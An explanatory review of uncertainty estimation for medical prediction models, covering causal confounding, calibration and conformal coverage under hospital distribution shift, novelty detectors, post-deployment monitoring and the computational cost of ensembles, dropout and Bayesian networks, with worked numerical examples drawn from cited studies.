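Causal methods start with assumptions about what influences what, usually drawn as a diagram with arrows. Das and Tan (2026), in *From Signals to Causes*, propose such a diagram for predicting lung cancer from CT scans. Risk factors such as smoking affect the disease, the disease affects both the scan and the outcome, and the scanner affects only the scan. A good prediction should therefore change if the patient had never smoked but stay the same if the hospital had used a different scanner. The article is conceptual and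 has no experiments, and its basic equations omit treatment and don't specify what determines the choice of scanner. At Mount Sinai, staff use portable machines for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, so the diagram would need an arrow from the patient's condition to the scanner.

A diagram also shows which factors an analysis must account for. Suppose 5,000 patients take a drug and 5,000 don't, and doctors prefer to give it to severely ill patients. Severity is then a confounder, a factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome.

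| | Severely ill: patients | Severely ill: died | Mildly ill: patients | Mildly ill: died | All: died |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 4,000 | 30% | 1,000 | 5% | 25% |
| No drug | 1,000 | 40% | 4,000 | 10% | 16% |

Overall, the drug seems to raise the risk of death by 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 7.4 to 10.6. Within each group, however, it lowers the risk. Half of the patients are severely ill, so the adjusted risks are (30% + 5%)/2 = 17.5% with the drug and (40% + 10%)/2 = 25% without it. The adjusted effect is a reduction of 7.5 points, with an interval of 5.6 to 9.4. Both intervals are narrow, but they are on opposite sides of zero. Feuerriegel and colleagues likewise warn that missing a confounder can give an effect the wrong sign.

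The adjusted interval describes a treatment effect, so it is the right kind of interval for deciding whether to prescribe the drug. It still covers only the chance involved in sampling patients. Feuerriegel and colleagues list the assumptions it needs:

- One patient's treatment doesn't affect another patient's outcome, and the treatment means the same thing for everyone.
- Every type of patient has some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of not getting it. The asthma data fail this condition.
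- The data include every confounder. Nobody can confirm this from the data alone.

A sensitivity bound shows how much a confounder missing from the data could matter. In the drug example, the adjusted risk of death is 25/17.5 = 1.43 times as high without the drug as with it. Suppose that frailty, which nobody recorded, multiplies the risk of death by a and is b times as common among patients who didn't take the drug. Ding and VanderWeele proved in 2016 that such a factor can inflate the ratio by at most

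B = a × b / (a + b − 1).

The worst case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose that a and b are both 2, the drug does nothing, and patients who aren't frail have a risk of r. If all the untreated patients and half the treated ones are frail, the average risk is 2r for the untreated and 1.5r for the treated. The ratio is 2/1.5 = 1.33, which matches the formula.

Dividing 1.43 by 1.33 gives 1.07, so frailty of this strength could explain most but not all of the drug's apparent benefit. To explain all of it, a and b would both have to be about 2.2, or one of them even larger. Allowing for sampling error, the ratio could be as low as 1.31, and a and b of about 2 would then be enough. Doctors can discuss whether a factor this strong is likely, which is more useful than saying only that the data might be confounded.

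If hidden confounding could be of any strength, the data are compatible with anything from a 45.5-percentage-point reduction in risk to a 54.5-point increase. This range is always 100 points wide for a yes-or-no outcome, however many patients the hospital studies. The narrower intervals therefore depend on causal assumptions as well as data.

### Does a diagnosis need a causal model?

Many medical networks detect conditions such as fractures, tumours or diabetic eye disease, and don't recommend treatments. They don't need to estimate a treatment effect if the condition is already present at the time of the scan, the label comes from a reliable test, and doctors know from trials how to treat it. For example, whether a mole is a melanoma doesn't depend on what the surgeon does next. In such cases, calibration and coverage on similar patients are reasonable measures of uncertainty.

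Developers of a diagnostic model need some causal knowledge when treatment has already changed the image. A network that detects collapsed lungs by the drains used to treat them doesn't need to estimate treatment effects, but its developers need to know that the drain comes after the diagnosis. Testing in other hospitals may not expose the error, because doctors there use drains too. Zech and colleagues note that a model relying on shortcuts that reflect common medical practice may generalise well and still be of little clinical use.

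Predictions of future risk can inform some decisions even when the model does not represent causes. A hospital can use them to estimate how many beds it will need next month, as long as care stays the same. Doctors can also combine a patient's predicted risk with a trial result to estimate the benefit of a treatment. If a trial shows that a drug reduces heart attacks by a quarter, a patient's 20% risk would fall by about 5 percentage points, provided that 20% is the risk without the drug.

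Suppose instead that a third of similar patients in the training data were already taking the drug and were otherwise like the rest. The risk without the drug would then be 20% / (2/3 + 1/3 × 0.75) = 21.8%, and the drug would lower it by 5.5 points. Few doctors would change their decision because of the extra half a point. The error was far larger for the asthma patients because all of them had received a treatment that cut their risk by three quarters.

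## Do the estimates hold when data are incomplete, corrupted or from another hospital?

Uncertainty estimates come from the same data as the predictions. Developers fit every network in an ensemble to data from one group of patients, and they choose a temperature or a conformal cut-off using patients from the same source. If patients at a new hospital differ from these (distribution shift), both the prediction and its uncertainty estimate can be wrong.

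When data are incomplete, corrupted or from another hospital, stated probabilities and coverage may stop matching what happens to patients. In tests so far, this has happened easily. Uncertainty estimates may also stop ranking wrong predictions as more uncertain than right ones, which in these tests has been common with medical records and less common with images.

### Five kinds of change

A change in disease frequency has the most predictable effect. Suppose that 62.5% of patients at the training hospital have kidney disease, compared with 23.7% at a new one, and that the disease looks the same in both places. The network gives a patient a risk of 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. Before any test, the odds of disease are 1.667 at the first hospital and 0.311 at the second, so the correct odds at the second are

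4 × 0.311 / 1.667 = 0.75,

which is a risk of 43%. The odds change by the same factor for every patient, so AUROC stays the same while calibration fails.

Coverage changes too. If prediction sets contain the right answer for 96% of sick patients and 80% of healthy ones, coverage is 90% at the first hospital and 84% at the second. A separate cut-off for each diagnosis would prevent this loss by making coverage 90% among both the sick and the healthy.

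New patient groups change the mix of cases, so average coverage falls if a group with low coverage becomes more common, even if measurements still mean the same thing. New equipment changes the measurements themselves, so the same patient can get a different prediction. For example, a sharp CT reconstruction kernel made a program misjudge lung nodules. Nobody can know how new equipment will affect calibration or coverage without testing it.

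Corrupted inputs include typing errors and mixed-up units. A creatinine level of 1 milligram per decilitre is about 88 micromoles per litre, so confusing the two units makes the value wrong by a factor of about 88. Such errors can push a prediction close to 0% or 100%, and coverage among the affected patients can fall almost to zero.

Missing values are harder to notice because software often replaces them with the average. In the invented model used earlier, logit(p) = −4 + 0.5x, the blood test x averages 4 with a standard deviation of 2. For a patient without the test, the software fills in 4 and the model gives a risk of 12%. If tests are missing purely by chance, about two thirds of such patients have risks between 5% and 27%, and their average risk is 16%. The stated risk is therefore too low on average, and the model uses the filled-in value as if it had been measured. The networks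 in an ensemble wouldn't necessarily disagree about these patients, since each receives a typical value. In practice, doctors also choose whom to test, so a missing result can be evidence about the patient's condition.

### Intensive-care records multiplied by 10,000

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested whether uncertainty estimates could be used to detect out-of-distribution patients in intensive care. They used 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital (the MIMIC-III dataset) and 38,072 stays at many US hospitals (eICU). The models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data, using 588 features computed from 14 measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood sugar.

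They compared logistic regression, a single network with and without temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, a variational Bayesian network and three kinds of ensemble. For comparison, they added two models that don't predict death and only learn what ordinary records look like. One was an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and tries to rebuild it. A large rebuilding error marks the record as unusual. The mortality models all had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85, except the Bayesian network, which had 0.61 to 0.63.

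In the first test, the researchers multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 in every test record, and repeated this for 100 features. A good uncertainty score should be higher for the corrupted records than for the originals, and separate the two more clearly as the factor grows. Most methods instead gave the corrupted records lower uncertainty than the originals, and AUROC fell far below 0.5. The autoencoder and the other model of ordinary records did well, as did the Bayesian network and one ensemble that pulls each of its networks towards a different random set of weights.

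The second test left groups of patients out of training and then checked whether the models were more uncertain about them. The groups included women, men, Black patients, white patients, emergency admissions, planned admissions, and people with epilepsy or kidney failure. The only group the models detected was newborns. Newborns differed significantly from the other patients on 70% of the features, more than any other group in the Boston data.

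Detecting newborns mattered because the models predicted their deaths poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.34 to 0.52. For most other groups in the Boston data, AUROC stayed between 0.77 and 0.88, excluding the Bayesian network, so failing to flag those patients mattered less. The failure to flag emergency admissions was more worrying, because AUROC fell to between 0.71 and 0.75 and the uncertainty scores did no better than guessing at recognising these patients. Part of that drop may come from a lack of training data, since emergency admissions made up 87% of the patients and were left out of training.

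In the third test, the researchers used each dataset as unfamiliar data for models trained on the other. The two datasets hardly overlapped when plotted together, yet most uncertainty scores did not reliably separate them. The models of ordinary records again separated them best. Mortality predictions remained accurate on the other dataset, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.91 for all the predictive models except the Bayesian network.

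### Why the networks became more confident

Ulmer and colleagues attribute the result to how a network divides the space of possible patients. It draws a boundary between likely survivors and likely deaths, and the regions on either side extend without limit. A record far from the boundary gets a confident prediction even if no training patient was near it.

Far from the training data, the logit of a network with the usual kind of units changes linearly with the input. Suppose, as an invented example, that the logit is −2 + 0.8x, where x is a laboratory value. At x = 1, the predicted risk is 23%. If someone enters 10 by mistake, the logit is 6 and the predicted risk is 99.8%. At x = 100, the logit is 78 and the predicted risk is indistinguishable from 100%.

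An ensemble doesn't necessarily help. Suppose three networks have slopes of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. At x = 1 they give risks of 21%, 23% and 25%. At x = 100 their logits are much further apart, at 68, 78 and 88, but the sigmoid turns all three into 100%, so the risks no longer show the disagreement. They would still differ if some slopes were positive and others negative, because the networks would then give 0% and 100%. This may be why the ensemble with different random anchors did better, since Ulmer's team thinks the anchors made its networks more diverse.

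### Later work on medical records

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, repeated the exercise with newer data and many more methods. They included a transformer adapted to tables of patient data, and distance scores, which compare the network's internal signals for a patient with those for the training patients. The table gives the AUROC of four of the scores for detecting corrupted eICU records.

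| Score | Feature × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability, plain network | 0.405 | 0.271 | 0.142 |
| Predicted probability, transformer | 0.509 | 0.558 | 0.713 |
| Distance from training patients, ResNet | 0.744 | 0.889 | 0.913 |
| Separate model of how crowded the data are near the patient | 0.844 | 0.894 | 0.905 |

The plain network failed as it had in 2020. The transformer's confidence moved in the right direction, though in a small artificial example its confidence still rose as inputs moved away from the data in some directions. The last two scores worked well because they directly measure how unfamiliar the input is. A rule that rejects physically impossible values would probably also work for errors this large, without a network.

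Whole datasets from elsewhere were also easy to detect. An autoencoder distinguished eICU from MIMIC-IV (a newer version of the Boston data) with an AUROC of 0.965 or higher, whichever it was trained on. Subtler differences were hard to detect. When the training data contained only patients over 70, no method detected younger patients with an AUROC above 0.57. Azizmalayeri and colleagues note that the groups may overlap so much that many of the younger patients aren't unusual in any way relevant to the model.

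### Missing measurements in 82 hospitals

In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) studied how missing values affect coverage. They predicted death in hospital for 106,488 patients at 82 eICU hospitals and 58,879 patients in six units of the Boston hospital. Training, calibration and testing always used different hospitals or units.

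A single conformal cut-off with a target of 90% gave different coverage for patients with and without a particular measurement. In the worse-covered group, coverage missed the target by an average of 2.9 to 8.3 percentage points, depending on the dataset and model. Using a separate cut-off for each group reduced the error to between 1.7 and 5.2 points. Grouping patients into three levels of predicted risk did even better in five of the six comparisons, so a missing measurement may matter partly because it is associated with higher or lower risk.

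The improvement shrank for all three types of model when measured within individual hospitals in the eICU data, and for one of them separate cut-offs became slightly worse than a single one. This is partly because errors at different hospitals can cancel out when their results are combined. If coverage is 85% at one hospital and 95% at another of the same size, the combined coverage is 90%, although neither hospital has the intended 90%. Separate cut-offs also can't help if patients with the same missing test are harder to predict at the new hospital than at the old ones.

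Failures can be much larger when several things change at once. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five simple models to detect kidney disease using 400 patients from a hospital in India, then applied them to 97 patients in Boston. The disease was much rarer in Boston (23.7% compared with 62.5%), and seven of the 24 inputs were missing, so Eniolade filled them in with typical Indian values. Coverage fell from 80–98% to 21–25%, and AUROC fell from a perfect 1.00 to about 0.5.

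Differences in disease frequency alone can't explain such a large drop in coverage. For the logistic regression, coverage in Boston was 23.7%, equal to the share of patients who had the disease, and every prediction set contained one answer. This would happen if the model classified all 97 patients as ill. Missing inputs, or tests recorded differently in the two countries, are more likely causes. The study is small, and none of the models was a deep network, but the failure of the coverage guarantee doesn't depend on the type of model.

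### Degraded and unfamiliar images

Results on images are better. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) trained a network to outline blood vessels in retinal photographs, then degraded 20 test images with noise and blur. The strong version also lowered the resolution. Overlap with the true outline runs from 0 to 1. The AUROC column shows how well the uncertainty score ranked wrong pixels above correct ones. The last column shows how much deferring the most uncertain pixels reduced the error rate among the rest.

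| Degradation | Overlap | AUROC of uncertainty | Reduction in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.765 | 45.6% |
| Mild | 0.517 | 0.648 | 7.9% |
| Strong | 0.186 | 0.655 | 25.0% |

Under mild degradation, the uncertainty score's AUROC fell 44% of the way to 0.5, which is chance, while overlap fell by 32%. Deferral then removed few errors. A hospital with slightly blurred photographs would have had worse outlines and much less warning about where they were wrong. Maganti concludes that uncertainty degrades more slowly than the outlines do. That is true of the strong degradation, but the comparison understates the loss in the uncertainty score because it does not measure AUROC from 0.5.

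A real change of dataset did less harm. On two other collections of retinal photographs, one of which was of children, overlap fell from 0.791 to about 0.73, while the AUROC of uncertainty fell only from 0.850 to 0.846 and 0.835.

Ou, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis*, found something similar in CT. Their network turns an ordinary scan of the abdominal aorta into an imitation of one made with contrast dye. They trained it on patients from Oxford and tested it on 61 patients from five other places in Poland, Britain, Greece, Brazil and Belgium. Monte Carlo dropout still identified failed images with an AUROC above 0.8 under most definitions of failure. Some of these patients had stents, which did not appear in the training data. Five of the six uncertainty methods detected slices with stents with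 an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85, though the 1,575 slices came from only 18 patients.

One possible reason for the difference from medical records is that pixels have a fixed range. A pixel's brightness can't be multiplied by 10,000, as a mistyped blood test result can, so an image can't differ as much from the training data.

### Tissue slides from another hospital

The outlines and synthetic scans test whether uncertainty estimates can identify errors, whereas *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (Zheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested the probabilities themselves. The researchers trained models to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using 302,000 small tissue images from three hospitals, and tested them on 85,000 from a hospital not included in training. Hospitals prepare, stain and scan tissue differently, so the test involved a real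 change in equipment and procedure.

| Model | Calibration error (ECE) | Accuracy | Tumours missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, sampled | 0.021 | 97.3% | 3% | 0.992 |
| U-Net | 0.092 | 81.7% | 22% | 0.893 |
| Gaussian process, fast approximation | 0.173 | 84.8% | 30% | 0.994 |
| Small network on pre-computed features | 0.189 | 81.1% | 38% | 0.956 |
| Vision transformer | 0.387 | 54.8% | 80% | 0.651 |

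The sampled Gaussian process was far better calibrated than the networks. Some of its advantage comes from an unequal comparison, because the U-Net and the vision transformer were trained from scratch, whereas both Gaussian processes and the small network used features from a model trained on about 40 million tissue images. The small network is the fairest comparison, and its ECE was still nine times as high as the sampled Gaussian process's. Zheng and colleagues ran each neural network only once. They also warn that the figures don't show how much the change of hospital worsened the results, because the dataset they used for comparison contains different images.

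The two Gaussian processes ranked the images almost equally well. The fast one missed ten times as many tumours because its probabilities were too low at the new hospital, which put many tumours below the 50% threshold. A correction based on local cases could probably have detected most of the tumours it missed.

An ensemble can also rank cases by uncertainty more reliably than a single network after a change of hospital. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) reports that ensemble uncertainty still identified likely errors when models were moved between two collections of lymph-node slides, while uncertainty from a single model did not always do so.

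### How coverage breaks, and how weights can repair it

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only if new patients are exchangeable with the calibration patients. Suppose that 80% of calibration patients are under 70, and that the cut-off gives 95% coverage for them and 70% for older patients. Average coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. At a new hospital where 60% of patients are in the older group, the same cut-off gives average coverage of 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%.

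In 2019 Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to repair this by counting some calibration patients more than others. Each patient's weight is

w(x) = (how common patients like x are at the new hospital) / (how common they are in the calibration data).

Here the weight is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for a younger patient and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for an older one. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) gives the share of calibration patient i, when the new patient is x, as

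p_i = w(x_i) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x)).

The cut-off is then the score at which these shares, added up from the lowest score, reach 90%. The new patient's share is assigned to an infinitely high score, because nobody knows the true diagnosis yet. Older patients had higher (worse) scores, so their extra weight raises the cut-off, enlarges the sets and restores average coverage to 90%.

By a standard formula for weighted samples, weighting the 100 patients unequally reduces the information they carry to about that of 50 equally weighted patients. If only two of the 100 had been older, each would have had a weight of 30. A new older patient would then have 30/130 = 23% of the total weight. The other patients' shares could never add up to 90%, so the set would have to list every diagnosis.

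The method also needs three things to be true, which *KMM-CP* (2026) sets out:

- Patients with the same measurements have the same chance of disease at both hospitals. A new scanner or a new treatment policy can break this condition.
- The calibration data include every type of patient that the new hospital sees. No weight can make up for a group with no members.
- The weights are correct.

Hospitals don't know the weights and have to estimate them. *COMPASS* (2025), a paper on measurements taken from outlined medical images, describes the usual method: train a second model to tell calibration cases from new ones. This requires new scans but no new diagnoses. The method works when the two groups overlap, but it could fail completely with chest X-rays. Zech's network recognised the source hospital more than 99.9% of the time, and a second model that accurate would give nearly every calibration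 patient a weight close to zero.

Without reliable weights, a hospital can still, in theory, put an upper limit on how much coverage it loses. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) cites a proof by Barber and colleagues that the loss is no greater than a measure of how far the two populations differ. In the simplest case, if no event's probability differs by more than 5 percentage points between the original hospital and the new one, coverage can't fall by more than 5 points. But the new hospital would need diagnosed local patients to check how far the probabilities differ, and with those patients it could measure coverage directly.

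### Recalibrating on local patients

The most dependable remedy is to recalibrate with data from patients at the hospital that will use the model, which leaves the network unchanged. Conformal prediction then regains its full guarantee, at least until conditions change again.

Correcting only for disease frequency takes even less data. Adding one number to every logit changes the 80% in the kidney example to 43%. About 280 local patients are enough to estimate a frequency of 24% to within 5 percentage points. The correction is right only if the disease looks the same at both hospitals.

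A model calibrated at one hospital can still be badly calibrated at another. Eniolade had corrected four of the five models on Indian patients, leaving calibration errors of 2.2% or less, but in Boston the errors of those four were between 68% and 76%. Local recalibration could have removed most of that error, but it couldn't have made the models useful. Their AUROC was about 0.5, which means they ranked patients about as well as chance, so the best calibrated prediction would give every patient the same risk of roughly 24%.

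Hospitals that share one cut-off should also check it separately at each site. Results from You and colleagues show that a method can look better when all hospitals are pooled without improving results at a particular one.

### Separate novelty detectors

A novelty detector is a second model used only to recognise unfamiliar cases. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation Under Distribution Shift via Difference Reconstruction* (Xu, Wang and Fan, 2026) describes one for a network that detects glaucoma in retinal photographs. The detector rebuilds each photograph twice, from two different layers of the network, and treats the difference between the two versions as a sign of unfamiliarity. The table gives its AUROC for distinguishing familiar images from those in four unfamiliar sets.

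| Score | Retinal photographs (PAPILA) | Retinal photographs (ACRIMA) | Skin | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty detector | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bayesian network | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

A hospital is more likely to receive retinal photographs from another camera than pictures of skin, so the first two columns matter most. Monte Carlo dropout and entropy did worst in those columns. Rebuilding the photograph only once, from the last layer, gave 0.86 on PAPILA, so the second version adds little.

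Novelty detectors don't always outperform ordinary uncertainty scores. In the CT study by Ou and colleagues, a detector based on distance from the training data had an AUROC of only 0.43 to 0.44 for stents, worse than guessing and far below the ordinary scores. Distance-based detection had worked well on intensive-care records, so a hospital has to test a detector on the kind of case it wants to identify.

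A network can also diagnose unfamiliar images correctly. The glaucoma network might do so for many of the PAPILA photographs, and flagging those would create work without preventing errors. When unusual cases are rare, false alarms can far outnumber genuine ones. If one scan in 100 is unusual, and a detector flags 80% of unusual scans and 10% of ordinary ones, only about 7% of the scans it flags will be unusual.

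### Monitoring after installation

Monitoring can catch unexpected changes if diagnoses or outcomes become known soon enough. With 100 recent patients, a fall in coverage from 90% to 80% is more than three standard deviations, so a hospital would usually notice it. Detecting a fall to 87% as clearly takes about 1,000 patients. Death in hospital is known within weeks, but a model of ten-year risk could be wrong for years before the hospital found out.

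A hospital can check a model's inputs as soon as they arrive, tracking how often each test is missing, which scanners its images come from and how many values lie outside the usual range. Such checks would catch a change of units on the first day. The hospital can't use them to tell how much coverage has fallen, because the same rise in missing tests could be harmless at one hospital and serious at another.

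Maganti also proposes monitoring the uncertainty score. Staff would check a small set of local images by hand, and if the score's AUROC for finding errors fell below about 0.70, they would stop deferring single pixels and send whole images for review. Both levels of degradation in the retinal test would have triggered the switch. But the threshold comes from the same 20 images, and nobody has yet tried the rule in a hospital.

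## How much computation do the estimates cost?

Running or training a network several times takes several times as much computation. Training is done once, before the model is used on patients, but computing the estimates takes time for every scan. This time matters most when someone is waiting for the result. The memory required limits which machines can run the model.

### What each method costs

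The table gives approximate costs as multiples of the cost of one ordinary network.

| Method | Training | Stored weights | Computation per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conformal prediction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Test-time augmentation, six copies | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 30 passes | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction also need one run over a set of calibration patients. With 99 patients and 2 seconds per scan, that takes about three minutes.

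*Benchmarking Scalable Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Organ Segmentation* (Adams and Elhabian, 2023) compares the computing requirements and results of networks that outline the pancreas and its tumours in CT scans. In the table below, the running times for the two dropout methods are for 30 passes. The last column gives the average error remaining as correct labels replace the network's predictions, starting with the most uncertain; lower is better.

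| Method | Training (hours) | Stored weights (MB) | Running time (seconds) | Overlap with true outline | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 4.8 | 19 | 0.26 | 71.0% | 8.7 |
| Ensemble of four | 19.2 | 77 | 1.03 | 72.4% | 4.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.7 | 19 | 7.6 | 70.2% | 8.9 |
| Concrete dropout | 10.2 | 19 | 11.1 | 73.1% | 4.3 |
| BatchEnsemble, four members | 12.6 | 19 | 0.87 | 64.0% | 6.3 |

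Monte Carlo dropout took 30 times as long as the single network and located errors no better than the single network's own probabilities. Concrete dropout, which learns during training what share of units to switch off in each layer, did about as well as the ensemble and needed only four passes (1.5 seconds) to reach a remaining error of 4.7. However, the ensemble did better on patients with larger tumours than those in the training data. BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, saved storage but little running time, and its outlines were less accurate. The test set had only about 46 scans, so the small differences could be due to chance.

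A single network also needed 1.2 GB of working memory. Four networks need 4.8 GB if they run at the same time, but only 1.2 GB if they run one after another.

Extra passes bring diminishing returns. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the standard deviation estimated from S passes has a relative error of about

1 / √(2(S − 1)).

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, puts the error in the measured spread at 35% for five networks and 16% for 20 dropout passes. With five networks, the true spread could therefore easily be 5 or 11 percentage points when the measured spread is 8. Increasing the passes from 20 to 100 only reduces the error to 7%.

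How well uncertainty estimates detect errors depends on the kind of pass as well as the number. Maganti found that uncertainty from test-time augmentation, using six rotated or flipped copies of a retinal photograph, identified wrong pixels with an AUROC of 0.881 and took 0.86 seconds, compared with 0.722 and 2.65 seconds for 30 dropout passes. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compared the two methods at equal numbers of passes (two, four or six), and test-time augmentation detected errors better in all 24 comparisons across four datasets.

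Waiting time doesn't always increase in proportion to the number of passes. Maganti's ensemble of five networks took 3.90 seconds, 49 times as long as one ordinary pass. Loading each network into memory might explain some of the extra time.

### A scan and an ultrasound frame

Suppose a network takes 2 seconds to analyse a CT scan and all runs happen in sequence on one processor. An ensemble of five takes 10 seconds, and 30 dropout passes take 60 seconds. Even at 60 seconds a scan, one processor can handle 1,440 scans a day. Routine scans usually wait much longer than a minute for a radiologist, so the extra time would not usually delay the report. If 100 scans arrived in one busy hour, 40 would still be waiting at the end, but a second processor would prevent that backlog. Sizemore and Liang (2026), in *PULSE*, warn that repeated passes can be prohibitive on clinical imaging workstations.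 That seems too strong for routine scans, unless the workstation is slow or is doing other work at the same time.

Live ultrasound needs fast estimates because the operator moves the probe in response to the picture. If one network takes 20 milliseconds per frame, it can analyse 50 frames a second. Five such networks run one after another as an ensemble take 100 milliseconds, or 10 frames a second, and 30 dropout passes take 600 milliseconds, or fewer than two frames a second. Running the ensemble in parallel on five processors would restore the rate to 50 frames a second but would not reduce the total computation.

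Using smaller networks can also make the computation manageable. *Echo-POSED* (Stenhede, Bjerke and colleagues, 2026) guides an operator in moving a heart ultrasound probe, and measures uncertainty from the disagreement among four networks with only 4 million weights each. Running all four takes 9 milliseconds per frame on a fast graphics processor and 44 milliseconds, or about 23 frames a second, on a workstation's ordinary processor. A portable scanner would probably be slower. Training four networks took little longer than training one, because preparing the images took most of the time.

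### Is uncertainty quantification NP-hard?

In 2018, Begoli and colleagues titled a section of their paper "Uncertainty Quantification is likely NP Hard". In the theory of computation, NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for solving every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

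One NP-hard problem is deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. Adding up any one selection is easy, but a list of 50 numbers has about 10¹⁵ possible selections, and each extra number doubles the count. Some methods avoid checking every selection, but none is known to be fast for every list.

Begoli's team was referring to multi-scale physical simulations, in which a supercomputer models a system at several levels, from small components to the whole. They compared the results of repeated runs with experiments at each level, but expected both the simulations and the measurements to become too large for this approach.

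Their argument for NP-hardness was an analogy with a proof in *Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard* (Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf, 2010). The proof concerns finding the equations that govern a system from measurements of its state at different times. A process that completes one cycle between two measurements can look the same as one that completes two or three. Each such process adds an unknown whole number of cycles, so the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. More precise measurements don't remove the difficulty.

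The analogy is suggestive but weak. Finding an unknown equation differs from measuring how much a known model's predictions vary, and Begoli's team didn't define a precise computational problem that someone could prove hard. The computation needed for the usual neural network methods doesn't grow exponentially either. Five networks need five times as much computation as one, whether or not the conjecture is true.

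Even if the problem were proved NP-hard, useful approximations could still exist, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Cubitt and colleagues describe an exact method that is practical for small systems. In medicine, *A Randomized Approximation Algorithm for Probabilistic Inference on Bayesian Belief Networks* (Chavez and Cooper, 1990) presents a randomised method for diagrams that link events, such as diseases and symptoms, by probabilities. Exact calculation with these diagrams is NP-hard, but the randomised method was efficient in many circumstances.

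Approximation has limits too. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, from Princeton's LIPS group, cites a 1993 proof by Dagum and Luby that even approximate calculation with these diagrams is NP-hard in general. It also points out that a computer can sometimes draw random samples efficiently from a distribution whose exact probabilities are too hard to compute. If a hospital can draw 400 independent samples, it can estimate any probability with a standard error of at most

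√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 2.5 percentage points,

however many uncertain inputs the model has. For a Bayesian neural network, the hard part is drawing samples from the right distribution of weights.

Begoli and colleagues drew a similar practical conclusion. They pointed out that programs for chess and Go play well using rules of thumb, and the dropout method in their cancer research is also an approximation.

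### Making only some of the weights uncertain

A Bayesian network takes less computation to train if most of its weights have fixed values. *Lowering the computational barrier* (2023) tested this on a network with 7.8 million weights that outlines brain tumours in MRI scans. It reports that the fully Bayesian version needed 95 GB of memory and 2,000 rounds of training, which took three days on eight graphics processors. The partial version, with one Bayesian layer, trained for 400 rounds, which would take about 14 hours if each round took as long as in the full version.

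The researchers chose the layer whose weights had the largest average effect on the output, which was near the start of the network. Of the 19 layers they tried, this one best reproduced the full version's uncertainty relative to its number of weights. They did not test whether the resulting uncertainty identified wrong outlines, and the full version is itself an approximation.

The partial network still needs 100 samples per image. Because the uncertain weights are near the start, nearly the whole network has to run 100 times. If they were in the output layer, the earlier layers would need to run only once. If the output layer took 1% of the 2 seconds for a CT scan, the other 99 samples would add 99 × 0.02 ≈ 2 seconds, for a total of about 4 seconds instead of 200. The output layer was the researchers' second choice. It had fewer weights but matched the full version's uncertainty less closely.

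Maganti could have saved computation in the same way, because the network applied dropout only just before its last layer. All 30 passes repeated the same calculation up to that point, so the software could have done it once. That placement may also help explain why dropout did poorly, since it varied only the end of the network.

Another option is to spread the uncertain weights throughout the network. *Sparse Bayesian Networks* (Abboud, Lombaert and Kadoury, 2024) made only the most influential 1% of weights Bayesian. This took 3.4 times as much computation as an ordinary network, compared with 5 times for an ensemble and 15 times for a fully Bayesian network.

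| Task | Single network | Ensemble of five | 1% Bayesian | Fully Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (accuracy) | 89.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% | 72.3% |
| Lung nodules (overlap) | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Skin lesions (overlap) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The partial network used a third less computation than the ensemble. Its Brier score was slightly worse on chest X-rays (0.064 compared with 0.053) but better on the other two tasks. Abboud and colleagues also count low entropy as a success, which is doubtful because an overconfident network has low entropy too.

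Leaving most weights fixed has theoretical support. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* that a network needs only a few random weights to represent a very wide range of predictive distributions. Across eight datasets, they found no systematic benefit from making every weight random.

### Getting an estimate from one network

Distillation trains a single network to imitate an ensemble. For an ensemble of five, developers still have to train all five networks and then a sixth, but the hospital stores and runs only the sixth. If the sixth is the same size as each of the others, this reduces storage and computing time per patient by about 80%.

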